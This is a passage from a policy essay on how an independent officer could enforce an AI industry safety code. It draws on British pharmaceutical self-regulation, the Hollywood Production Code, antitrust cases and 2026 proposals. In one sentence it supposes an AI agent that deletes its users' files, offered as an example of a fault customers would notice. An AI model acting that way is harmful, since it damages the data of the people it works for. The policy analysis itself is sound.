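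A case preparation manager decides whether a complaint should proceed, then takes no part in judging it. At least two panel members decide the case by majority, and the complainant must show that a breach is more likely than not. Either side can appeal to a board chaired by an independent lawyer. Company executives also sit on the board, but independent members must outnumber them in every case.

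The appeals often change the outcome. The parties appealed 14 of the 119 cases that arose from complaints in 2024, and eight of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Companies challenged 35 individual rulings against them and had 18 overturned. An AI officer who decided cases alone would probably make mistakes too, so signatories should be able to appeal the verdict as well as the redactions.

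The industry pays for the system. ABPI members pay an annual levy, which reaches £48,000 for the largest. In 2025 a member found in breach paid £5,000 for each matter if it accepted the ruling, or £13,000 if it appealed and lost. A company also pays if its complaint about a rival fails, but doctors and patients complain for free. These case charges brought in £1.64 million of the authority's £3.06 million income, which gives it a financial reason to find breaches. There is little sign that this has influenced its rulings, since the proportion of cases with a breach fell from 74% for complaints made in 2022 to 58% for those made in 2024.

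The authority publishes a report on every completed case. If a company has brought discredit on the industry, the authority also advertises the case in the medical press and makes the company contribute £4,000. For complaints received in 2024, it found breaches by 31 companies, including AstraZeneca, GSK and Pfizer.

Two features of the PMCPA's process would suit AI badly. Cases from 2024 took a year on average, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. The PMCPA also describes itself as "not an investigatory body as such" and relies mainly on evidence from the two sides. This works for advertisements, which competitors can read, but Google cannot see whether OpenAI skipped an internal test. Complaints from competitors would therefore help most with promises to publish something, such as a model card, and the officer would have to rely on employees and inspections to uncover other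 violations.

### Novo Nordisk's suspension

The ABPI's board can suspend or expel a member for the worst breaches. Between June 2021 and November 2022, the PMCPA examined a course, sponsored by the Danish company Novo Nordisk, that taught health professionals how to set up a weight-loss service. The course was "clearly linked" to the promotion of the company's drug Saxenda, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*.

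In March 2023 the ABPI suspended Novo Nordisk for two years, the eighth time in 40 years that its board had imposed a sanction this serious. The company lost its place on the board and its access to the association's briefings, but still had to obey the code, undergo two more audits and report on its progress every quarter. The association suspended the company even though the association's own former president was a senior manager there, as Research Professional News' *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years* pointed out.

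A year later, according to PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*, the board was still worried about the company's culture and doubted whether its global management had taken the suspension seriously enough. The board restored the company's membership in March 2025.

The suspension does not seem to have hurt Novo Nordisk's business much. Six months after it began, demand for the company's obesity and diabetes drugs made it the most valuable listed company in Europe. The repeated audits probably put more pressure on its managers than the loss of briefings did. A developer with the best model on the market could be just as indifferent to losing its place in an industry group.

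### Complaints as a weapon

A developer could file a complaint the week before a rival's launch, hoping to cause bad headlines or keep the rival's safety staff busy for a month. Drug companies have the same temptation. Medicines Australia's *The Standards for Intercompany Dialogue* (2024) tells companies not to use complaints "as a competitive tool" to distract one another from normal business.

The Australian rules make this harder. A company must set out its whole complaint at the start and cannot widen it later unless the other company agrees. The accused company has ten working days to reply, and the two must normally finish their discussions within 35 working days. If the accused company wants to complain in return, it must start a separate process.

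In Britain, a chief executive or someone of similar rank must approve a company's complaint about a rival, and the two companies must first try to settle it at a senior level. PMCPA's *Intercompany complaints* advises companies to cite as few clauses as possible, because they may have to pay for allegations that fail. According to PMCPA's *Intercompany dialogue*, a company can ask an independent referee to review the authority's decision that it has not tried hard enough to settle.

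An AI code could adopt most of this, with larger charges. A £5,000 charge would hardly deter Google, so a company that complains without reasonable grounds should pay for the investigation. The officer should also be able to skip the discussions if a model may be dangerous, because they could delay action by several weeks.

A company might also avoid these rules by getting someone else to complain. The PMCPA classifies complainants by how they describe themselves, and it had not verified 46 of the 61 health professionals whose complaints went forward in 2025. There is no evidence in these figures that any of them were competitors, but an AI officer should ask every complainant whether a rival company is paying or directing them.

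### How Hollywood shut out films without a seal

For about two decades, Hollywood's studios largely solved the problem of outsiders by controlling the best cinemas. They had adopted a Production Code in 1930, with rules on subjects such as sex and crime, but had little means of enforcing it. In 1933 and 1934 Catholic leaders organised a boycott of films they considered indecent, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. The studios also feared intervention by President Roosevelt's government, according to Reason (2007).

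In 1934 the Hollywood studios' trade association put Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist and publicist, in charge of a new enforcement office. Studios needed Breen's consent to put a script into production and his office's seal on the finished film, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Some projects were never made. There were also delays, and MGM waited 12 years to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, according to Time.

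Much of Breen's work resembled confidential advice. In August 1939 he wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, about a draft script for the comedy that became *His Girl Friday*. Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office* reports that Breen considered the script broadly acceptable but listed some exceptions, including material that British censors would reject. Fixing such problems in a script cost far less than reshooting scenes. Pondillo's *Joseph Breen* (2009) quotes the film historian Leonard Leff, who thought that Breen helped producers turn dangerous material into something ambiguous.

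Producers listened to Breen because the major studios had agreed that their cinemas would not show a film without the seal. In 1945 the five largest studios had interests in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included at least 70% of the cinemas that showed new films first in cities of more than 100,000 people. A producer who defied Breen would lose most of the audience for new films in those cities. Each studio also knew its rivals faced the same rules, so it did not have to fear losing customers to a more daring film.

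In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* that the studios had broken competition law in the way they distributed and showed films. Over the next decade they gave up their cinemas, and the new owners could book any film that would sell tickets. In 1953 Breen's office refused a seal to *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that treated seduction lightly. United Artists released it anyway, and it earned several times what it had cost. Two years later the company also released *The Man with the Golden Arm*, a drama about heroin addiction, without a seal, and it too succeeded. The industry soon relaxed its ban on films about drugs, and in 1968 it replaced the seal with age ratings.

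The loss of the cinemas was one of several causes of the code's decline. Television was taking away audiences, and in 1952 the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films, which reduced the threat of government censorship. But *The Moon Is Blue* showed producers that they could make money without the seal, and companies will not keep to a code if they can profitably ignore the penalty for breaking it.

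The closest equivalents to cinemas in AI are cloud computing companies, app stores and the websites where people download models. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed to host only models whose makers accepted the officer's findings, a start-up would find it hard to stay outside the code. But Microsoft and Google would be shutting out competitors to their own models, as the studios did, which competition law might forbid. The agreement would have less effect on Meta, which has its own data centres, and on models that people can copy freely once they are online.

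### Keeping one company's secrets from another

Breen's staff read unreleased scripts from competing studios, and an AI officer's staff would see far more valuable secrets. An investigator who studies Google's methods for monitoring its agents in March will still remember them when she visits OpenAI in April. Even her questions could reveal what she learned. If she asks OpenAI's engineers whether they have tried a particular way of filtering training data, they may guess that Google uses it.

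The office would therefore need information barriers, which are rules and technical limits that stop confidential material from passing between teams. Each signatory could have its own team, whose files the other teams cannot open. Investigators who leave one team could wait a year before working on a direct competitor. For routine checks, every company could receive the same written questions, so that none could infer a rival's methods from them. The barriers should cover launch dates as well as technology, because a developer that learned a rival's date could rush to release its own model first.

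The officer still has to compare companies, and could do so using conclusions without technical details, for example that a Google safeguard stops 90% of a certain kind of attack. But it would be unfair to rule against OpenAI on evidence it could not see or challenge. The officer should either get Google's permission to disclose enough for OpenAI to reply, or ask an outside expert whom both companies trust to check whether the comparison is fair.

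A company that files a complaint should see only the published finding. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to file complaints just to read their rivals' evidence.

### Equal treatment and launch dates

An officer who only responded to complaints would find the most breaches at the companies whose staff speak most openly. The other companies might conclude that openness is a mistake. When a fault at one signatory is likely to be common, the officer should check whether every signatory has kept the same promise. The PMCPA did something similar in 2025, when it opened eight cases after one person complained about eight companies. The officer should also inspect every signatory once a year, even without a complaint.

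The timing of a finding can matter as much as its content. If the officer announces a breach the day before a launch, the developer may lose customers to a rival that has done the same thing but has not been caught. If the officer waits until after the launch, people will buy the product without knowing about the breach.

A ban on announcements by the officer before launches would not work, because developers launch too often. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, Chinese companies alone released 16 models in one month in 2026. If a developer launched a model every two months, a quiet period of 30 days before each launch would silence the officer for half the year. A company could also announce a minor product whenever it wanted to delay bad news.

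The officer would be fairer to rivals by publishing each finding a fixed number of days after completing it. The company under investigation could see the final text two days early, but its competitors, including any that had complained, would see it when the public does. The officer could publish after stock markets close to give investors time to read the finding. If a complaint arrives just before a launch, the officer should check the evidence before publicly confirming that a case exists. An immediate danger would justify a warning at any time.

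### Meta's case for acting alone

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies do not need to coordinate. On 15 September 2026, three days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote that every developer has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on security, without first asking competitors to do the same.

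Zuckerberg called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted a larger and more diverse group of them, according to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026). But ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta does not want any public or private body to govern AI safety for the whole industry.

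Two weeks after his statement, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord, whose signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, as Hindustan Times reported. This was less of a reversal than it seems, because the Accord lets each company hire its own auditor and answer to its own board, which fits Meta's preference for acting alone. An officer with authority over every signatory would be much harder to reconcile with that preference.

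Zuckerberg in effect disputes the table's 4, the payoff for breaking the code alone. He argues that users will reject agents that do not follow their instructions, and that companies face "significant" liability for harm. If he is right, that payoff might be only 2, and a company would be better off keeping the code as long as it expected its rivals to keep it.

This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files, but less so for a skipped test on biological weapons. Liability can also arrive very late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's statement, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Both services had been running for well over a decade by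 the time of the settlement.

### Chinese open-weight developers

Many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their objections concern who controls AI as well as how fast it develops. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, wrote in a July 2026 memo to staff that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. NDTV Profit reported that a DeepSeek engineer rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

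An article in the state newspaper China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. The article, which Tom's Hardware quotes in *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 that covers safety teams, rigorous testing and transparency, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was missing from a later round. These companies may therefore accept testing in principle but refuse to answer to an officer whom their American competitors helped choose.

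### How much can outsiders undermine a code?

The loss from 3 to 1 in the table assumes that the company outside the code is an equal competitor. Amodei has acknowledged that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer.

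Frontier developers' lead over open-weight models looks long enough for a short test before release. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. TechCentral reported that under Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body, developers would share models with the body up to 30 days before release. A full 30 days would use up a third of a three-month lead and a ninth of a nine-month one. The delay need not grow with each model, since a developer can keep training the next one while testers examine the last.

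Meta's models are ahead of the leading Chinese ones, so Meta's absence from a code would do more damage than DeepSeek's during a test of this length. That would change in a long pause, because Chinese developers could catch up.

A code could limit the risk with an escape clause. If a company outside the code released a comparable model without the promised tests, signatories could ask the officer to let them shorten their own tests. In the table, this would let the signatory get 2 instead of 1, so signing would not leave it worse off than having no code. The officer would decide whether the rival model was comparable, using a measure the signatories had fixed in advance. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards already depend on what competitors do, but each company judges that for itself. The clause should not cover promises such as protecting model weights, which a company has reason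 to keep whatever its rivals do.

The officer can also test models from some companies that never signed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the officer could run the same safety tests on DeepSeek's latest release as on a signatory's and publish the results side by side. The results would not show whether DeepSeek had tested the model before release, and nobody could recall the downloaded copies if it proved dangerous. But customers could at least see how the missing safeguards affected the model's behavior.

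Drug companies outside the ABPI can accept the PMCPA's authority without joining, and pay £6,000 for each matter they lose, compared with £5,000 for members. If a company refuses to accept that authority, the PMCPA passes the complaint to the government's medicines regulator. An AI officer could invite Meta or DeepSeek to answer a single complaint on similar terms. DeepSeek would be more likely to agree if Chinese developers had helped write the rules.

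## When would joint enforcement break competition law?

Rival developers that agree on common rules and on penalties for breaking them are also agreeing to limit how they compete. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would forbid almost every contract. A developer that decides alone to slow down does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement. But developers cannot avoid the law by leaving decisions to an officer, since courts can treat an association's rules as an agreement among its members.

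Courts condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se". The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output. If two bakeries agree on the price of a loaf, a court will not ask whether the price was fair. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". They ask whether the companies have enough of the market to matter, how the agreement harms competition, and whether it also helps competition. If the bakeries had agreed to stop using an unsafe additive, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the bakeries would have a good chance of winning.

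Company lawyers are so cautious because the penalties are severe. Courts can fine a company up to $100 million, or more in some cases, and imprison an executive for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for agreements that courts condemn outright. Anyone the agreement harmed, such as a start-up that lost sales, can also sue for three times their loss.

Some of an officer's acts are much riskier under competition law than others. No court appears to have ruled on a safety code for AI developers, so the ratings below are inferences from older cases.

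| Act | Likely risk in the US | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Low | Including prices, customers or launch dates |
| Applying a published safety standard | Low to moderate | Rivals writing the standard to suit their own models |
| Publishing a finding | Low to moderate | Rivals influencing the text, or using it to mislead customers |
| Expelling a member | Moderate | Cloud companies or customers agreeing to cut the member off |
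| Delaying a release | Moderate to high | A delay longer than the tests need, or one shared date |
| Agreeing to slow development | High | Almost any version without government approval |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce competition law, said companies could share technical information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. An officer could similarly warn every signatory about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards. But if the officer told Google when OpenAI planned to launch, and the two companies then adjusted their dates, a court might find that they had conspired through the officer, even if they never spoke to each other.

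The difference between delaying a release and slowing development is harder to see. Suppose a code requires outside tests that take three weeks. Each developer still decides when to finish a model, submit it for testing and start the next one. But if the signatories agree that nobody will launch before June, they have restricted output directly. Holland & Knight similarly distinguish companies that promise to slow down together from companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

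Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan for pacing AI development contains ideas of both kinds. One would require a model that showed a dangerous ability to pass certain safety checks before its developer went further, which resembles a product standard. Another would have developers limit the computing power they use for training, which looks much more like a restriction on output.

### When enforcement becomes a boycott

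In the 1930s American dress designers set up a private enforcement system more elaborate than those of most voluntary codes. The Fashion Originators' Guild wanted to stop cheap copies of its members' designs, which the law did not protect. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and allowed appeals. Members refused to sell to stores that stocked copies, and the guild audited members' books and fined those who sold to these stores anyway. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut off their supplies.

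The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941. It objected that a private group had set itself up as a kind of government, with its own rules, courts and punishments. It refused to consider whether copying was wrong. The guild's inspectors and appeals process did not make the system legal, because its purpose was to cut off competitors and the stores that dealt with them.

A safety justification did not protect a similar scheme from legal challenge twenty years later. Radiant Burners complained that the American Gas Association had refused to give its gas heater a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply gas for it. The company said its competitors had influenced the tests. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott.

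A joint refusal by cloud companies to host models that the officer had not approved would raise similar competition concerns. It would be safer for the officer to publish findings and let each cloud company, customer and insurer decide alone how to respond. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, notes that some insurers already refuse to cover products that fail approved standards. Hovenkamp also thinks that members of a standards body may agree not to use a product the body has found unsafe. The officer therefore has more freedom to discipline signatories than to punish companies that never joined.

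### Fair procedure and its limits

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a nonmember securities dealer in Dallas. It gave him no warning or hearing and refused to explain. Losing the lines badly damaged his business, because he could no longer get prices quickly or trade easily with the members.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court decided that a federal law allowing the exchange to regulate its members did not excuse its treatment of Silver. The exchange should have told him the charges and let him answer. Explaining its decision would also have made it harder for the exchange to hide any anticompetitive motive.

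Later courts have read the case narrowly. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a cooperative of office-supply stores had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal. The expelled store had to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that stores needed to compete.

Losing the right to advertise membership of an AI code would probably pass this test, because a developer can sell models without it. Losing access to computing power or to a shared database of attacks might not pass. Giving the developer notice, a chance to reply and an appeal would still help, because a court would have less reason to suspect that rivals arranged the penalty. But these procedures would not make a penalty lawful if its purpose was to get rid of a competitor.

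### Is safety a defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed bridges and buildings could kill people. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The justices reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

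This decision is awkward for a safety code because the best economic argument for an officer is that competition drives developers to skip tests they would prefer to run. In an American court, that may be one of the worst arguments developers could make. They would do better to argue that common tests benefit competition by helping customers compare products and trust them. Standards for electrical equipment rest on the same reasoning.

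Hovenkamp concludes that a private agreement simply to restrain innovation is unlikely to survive in court, because companies that want profits cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation. He allows that courts might accept such an agreement if it addressed a sufficiently powerful threat. A developer that relied on that possibility would be taking a large risk, since it would find out whether the courts agreed only after someone had sued.

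Hovenkamp cites a case about a promise that made products more dangerous. In 1969 the US government accused the leading American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on such agreements. An AI code should therefore set minimum protections and leave every developer free to exceed them. An agreement that no signatory would test for longer than a month would repeat what the government accused the carmakers of doing.

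### How competitors have misused standards

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a widely used safety code for boilers and answers questions about what it means. In 1971 the dominant maker of a boiler safety device was worried about a new competitor, Hydrolevel, whose version had a time delay. An executive at the dominant company served on the committee that interpreted the part of the code covering these devices. He and the committee's chairman drafted a question about time delays, and the chairman then wrote the reply. His company's sales staff used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.

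Hydrolevel sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the engineering society liable because the people who wrote the letter had appeared to speak for it. The Court did so even though the society's leaders had not approved the scheme and the society had gained nothing from it.

An AI officer would answer the same sort of questions, so this case is still relevant to the office despite its age. If an engineer on loan from Google drafted guidance implying that a rival's training method broke the code, Google's sales staff could show it to the rival's customers, and the office might have to pay for the damage. People who work for a signatory should therefore not draft answers or findings, and the officer should quickly correct any guidance shown to be misleading.

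Makers of steel pipe used votes to similar effect. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was considering a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring in more buildings under its electrical code. The steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988) the Supreme Court decided that a company could be sued for recruiting voters in this way, even though many state and local governments adopted the code as law. Hovenkamp writes that the association later reversed its decision and that builders now use plastic pipe widely.

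Courts are much more lenient toward standards that competitors have not taken control of. In *Eliason*, a 1980 federal appeals court decision, a manufacturer lost its challenge after a sanitation foundation did not approve its refrigerators. According to Hovenkamp, the foundation had given companies objective requirements before they sold their products, and a challenger had to show discrimination or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

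These cases suggest four rules for enforcing an AI code. The enforcer should publish its criteria in advance and apply them equally, give companies notice and a chance to reply, and let them appeal to people who did not make the first decision. It should also keep anyone with a financial interest out of interpretations, findings and penalties. The companies backing the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will have difficulty following the last rule if they also control how it interprets their commitments.

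### Two forms of partial protection

A 2004 American statute gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their standards work by its effects, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting that work is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The law covers interpreting a standard and checking whether products meet it, which would include much of what an officer does. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, follow fair procedures and offer appeals.

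The statute's protection covers the standards body but not the participating companies. If a start-up sued both the officer's organisation and OpenAI, OpenAI could still have to pay triple damages. The protection also does not cover agreements to divide markets, and it would probably not cover a punishment that went beyond judging whether a company had met the standard.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in writing before they carry it out, and the department may state in a business-review letter whether it currently intends to sue. This process resembles an officer's confidential advice, except that the department normally publishes both the request and the reply. The Federal Trade Commission offers advisory opinions for the same purpose.

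A favourable letter from the US Department of Justice does not stop a state or a competitor from suing, and the department can change its position. In 2015 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which writes technical standards, that it did not intend to challenge the institute's new patent policy. In 2020, under different leadership, it issued a supplement warning people not to treat the earlier letter as an endorsement.

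Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these letters often take months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw. That is a good reason not to rely on them in emergencies, but the delay matters less for a letter about the officer's permanent rules, because the signatories could submit those rules before the office opened.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

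AI companies had complained for years that fear of competition law kept them from working together on safety. Their position became more difficult in late 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on how competitors may collaborate. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

Some evidence supports the complaint. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to recognise distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all. A Just Security article quotes this testimony, but its writers had helped to shape a bill that would change the law, and they acknowledge that rivalry also discourages cooperation.

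That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks, including biological weapons, stolen models and AI that people can no longer control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

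The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but would not need its permission. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. The department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the delay seemed likely to increase the risks overall.

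An independent officer could make it easier to prove that a model was delayed for safety reasons. Developers almost always have commercial reasons to welcome a rival's delay, so a court might doubt their motives if they had arranged the delay among themselves. The court would have less reason for doubt if an officer with no shares in any of the developers had decided that the model needed more testing.

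The bill would still leave gaps. It does not mention expelling or fining a company, and its list of risks would not cover some promises in a code, such as labelling AI-generated content. The department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret, so a small developer might never learn that its largest competitors had agreed to a delay unless the officer published the fact.

Senator Adam Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists Google as the only frontier developer among the bill's endorsers. The demand became more prominent in September, when Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The officials who enforce the law, and two who used to, were unenthusiastic:

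- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the largest companies from competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already left room to cooperate on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern.
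- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective AI products.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that competition law did not prohibit legitimate work on security anyway.

These statements should reassure companies that want to warn each other about attacks, but they offer little reassurance to those that want to delay releases together. A legal briefing on Mondaq, which collects the statements, notes that the 2014 one on cyber threats does not settle how competition law treats agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and that private plaintiffs may sue regardless of the agencies' views.

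Woodward said on 17 September that his office was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI, and that no company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That seems to have changed by 7 October, when Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

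Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or business-review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case in doubting that the agencies could legally weigh safety against harm to competition. If that expert is right, guidance could clarify what companies may share and test together, but only Congress could safely authorise a joint slowdown.

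As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued guidance or a business-review letter on AI safety. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, and there has been no public sign of progress since. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But the Senate voted in July not to begin debating that bill, for reasons unrelated to AI.

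Even the existing protection for sharing information about cyber threats will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends the 2015 law that provides it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the same stalled defence bill.

### Standards agreements in the European Union

A code with signatories such as Mistral would also have to satisfy EU law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. To qualify, the companies must show that the agreement brings progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction is necessary and that real competition remains. The exemption gives them a more explicit way to argue for a restriction than American law does.

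Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on standards normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard and everyone can use it on fair terms. A code with penalties would not meet all these conditions, because signatories would have to follow it. It could still be legal, but the companies would have to assess its effects on competition. The guidelines are less strict about binding standards on sustainability, though it is unclear whether AI safety would count as sustainability.

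The Commission has also punished companies for agreeing to limit how safe their products were. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement.

### Would a code shut out smaller developers?

Critics of the large developers think safety rules could protect those companies as well as the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have raised the same concern in milder terms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

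This could happen in two ways without anyone behaving dishonestly. First, the cost of compliance could fall much harder on small companies. If outside tests cost $3 million for each model, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $30 million. Second, AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company which helps to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. A large developer might sincerely believe that its own method of monitoring models is the only safe one and write a standard that no cheaper method could meet.

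Supporters of cooperation reply that small developers are already at a disadvantage. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members, and that small companies are less able to afford lawyers to approve each conversation with a competitor. The Senate bill would protect small companies as well as large ones. A public standard could also help a start-up win customers, since a hospital that has never heard of the company might trust a test result from an independent office. Most start-ups do not train models near the frontier, so a code that applied only to models above a certain level of ability would not affect them.

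The critics are most persuasive about rules that bind companies that did not help write them, such as a hosting ban. Their argument is weaker against duties that only signatories accept, because a start-up can decline to sign and keep selling. But start-ups would be less free to decline if large customers began to require membership.

A code can reduce the danger by requiring results instead of particular methods, so that a start-up can pass with a cheaper safeguard if it works. The levy on signatories could pay for small companies' tests. The officer could also publish how often companies of different sizes pass, how long they wait and what they pay. If start-ups waited three times as long as Google for the same test, the delay would harm them whatever its cause, and they could take the published figures to a court or a regulator as evidence.

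## Does the officer need the law behind the code?

An officer whose powers come only from contracts can do little about a signatory that refuses to cooperate and nothing about a company that never signed. Executives and policy analysts disagree about whether such an officer is enough.

### Private enforcement, supervised enforcement or public authority

Supporters of private enforcement think the industry can largely regulate itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) discussed a voluntary commitment that the White House had released with leading developers. Londono considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg goes further and argues that each developer already has good reason to move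 safely without a common enforcer.

Under a voluntary code, the companies that most need an officer can refuse one. Private enforcement still has advantages, because developers know their models better than legislators do, signatories can amend a contract in weeks, and an officer can criticise conduct that is legal but breaks a promise.

A second group wants an industry body that answers to a government regulator. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Thomas (2026) had published a more detailed plan in Lawfare that April, titled *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Congress would create a new agency and make every large developer join the Frontier Model Forum, which would write and enforce safety rules. The agency would have the final say over the rules and the penalties. Thomas argues mainly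 that developers cut corners because their rivals do, so a body with voluntary membership cannot solve the problem.

Dario Amodei wants the government to hold more of the power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the developers, and that let the government block risky training. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks's objection also applies to Hassabis's and Thomas's proposals, since their industry bodies would give the largest developers an even more direct part in writing the rules.

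An officer could advise companies and investigate complaints in much the same way under any of these plans. The plans differ most in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate, and Britain has tried several of the possibilities with its supermarkets since 2002.

### How British supermarkets got an adjudicator

Britain's first supermarket code, which covered how supermarkets treated their suppliers, failed even though it had some legal force. Asda, Safeway, Sainsbury's and Tesco gave the government legally binding undertakings to follow it from March 2002, according to Hansard (2002), the record of debates in Parliament. The code provided for independent dispute resolution, but a supplier had to start the dispute, and few wanted to accuse a customer that could quickly stop buying from them.

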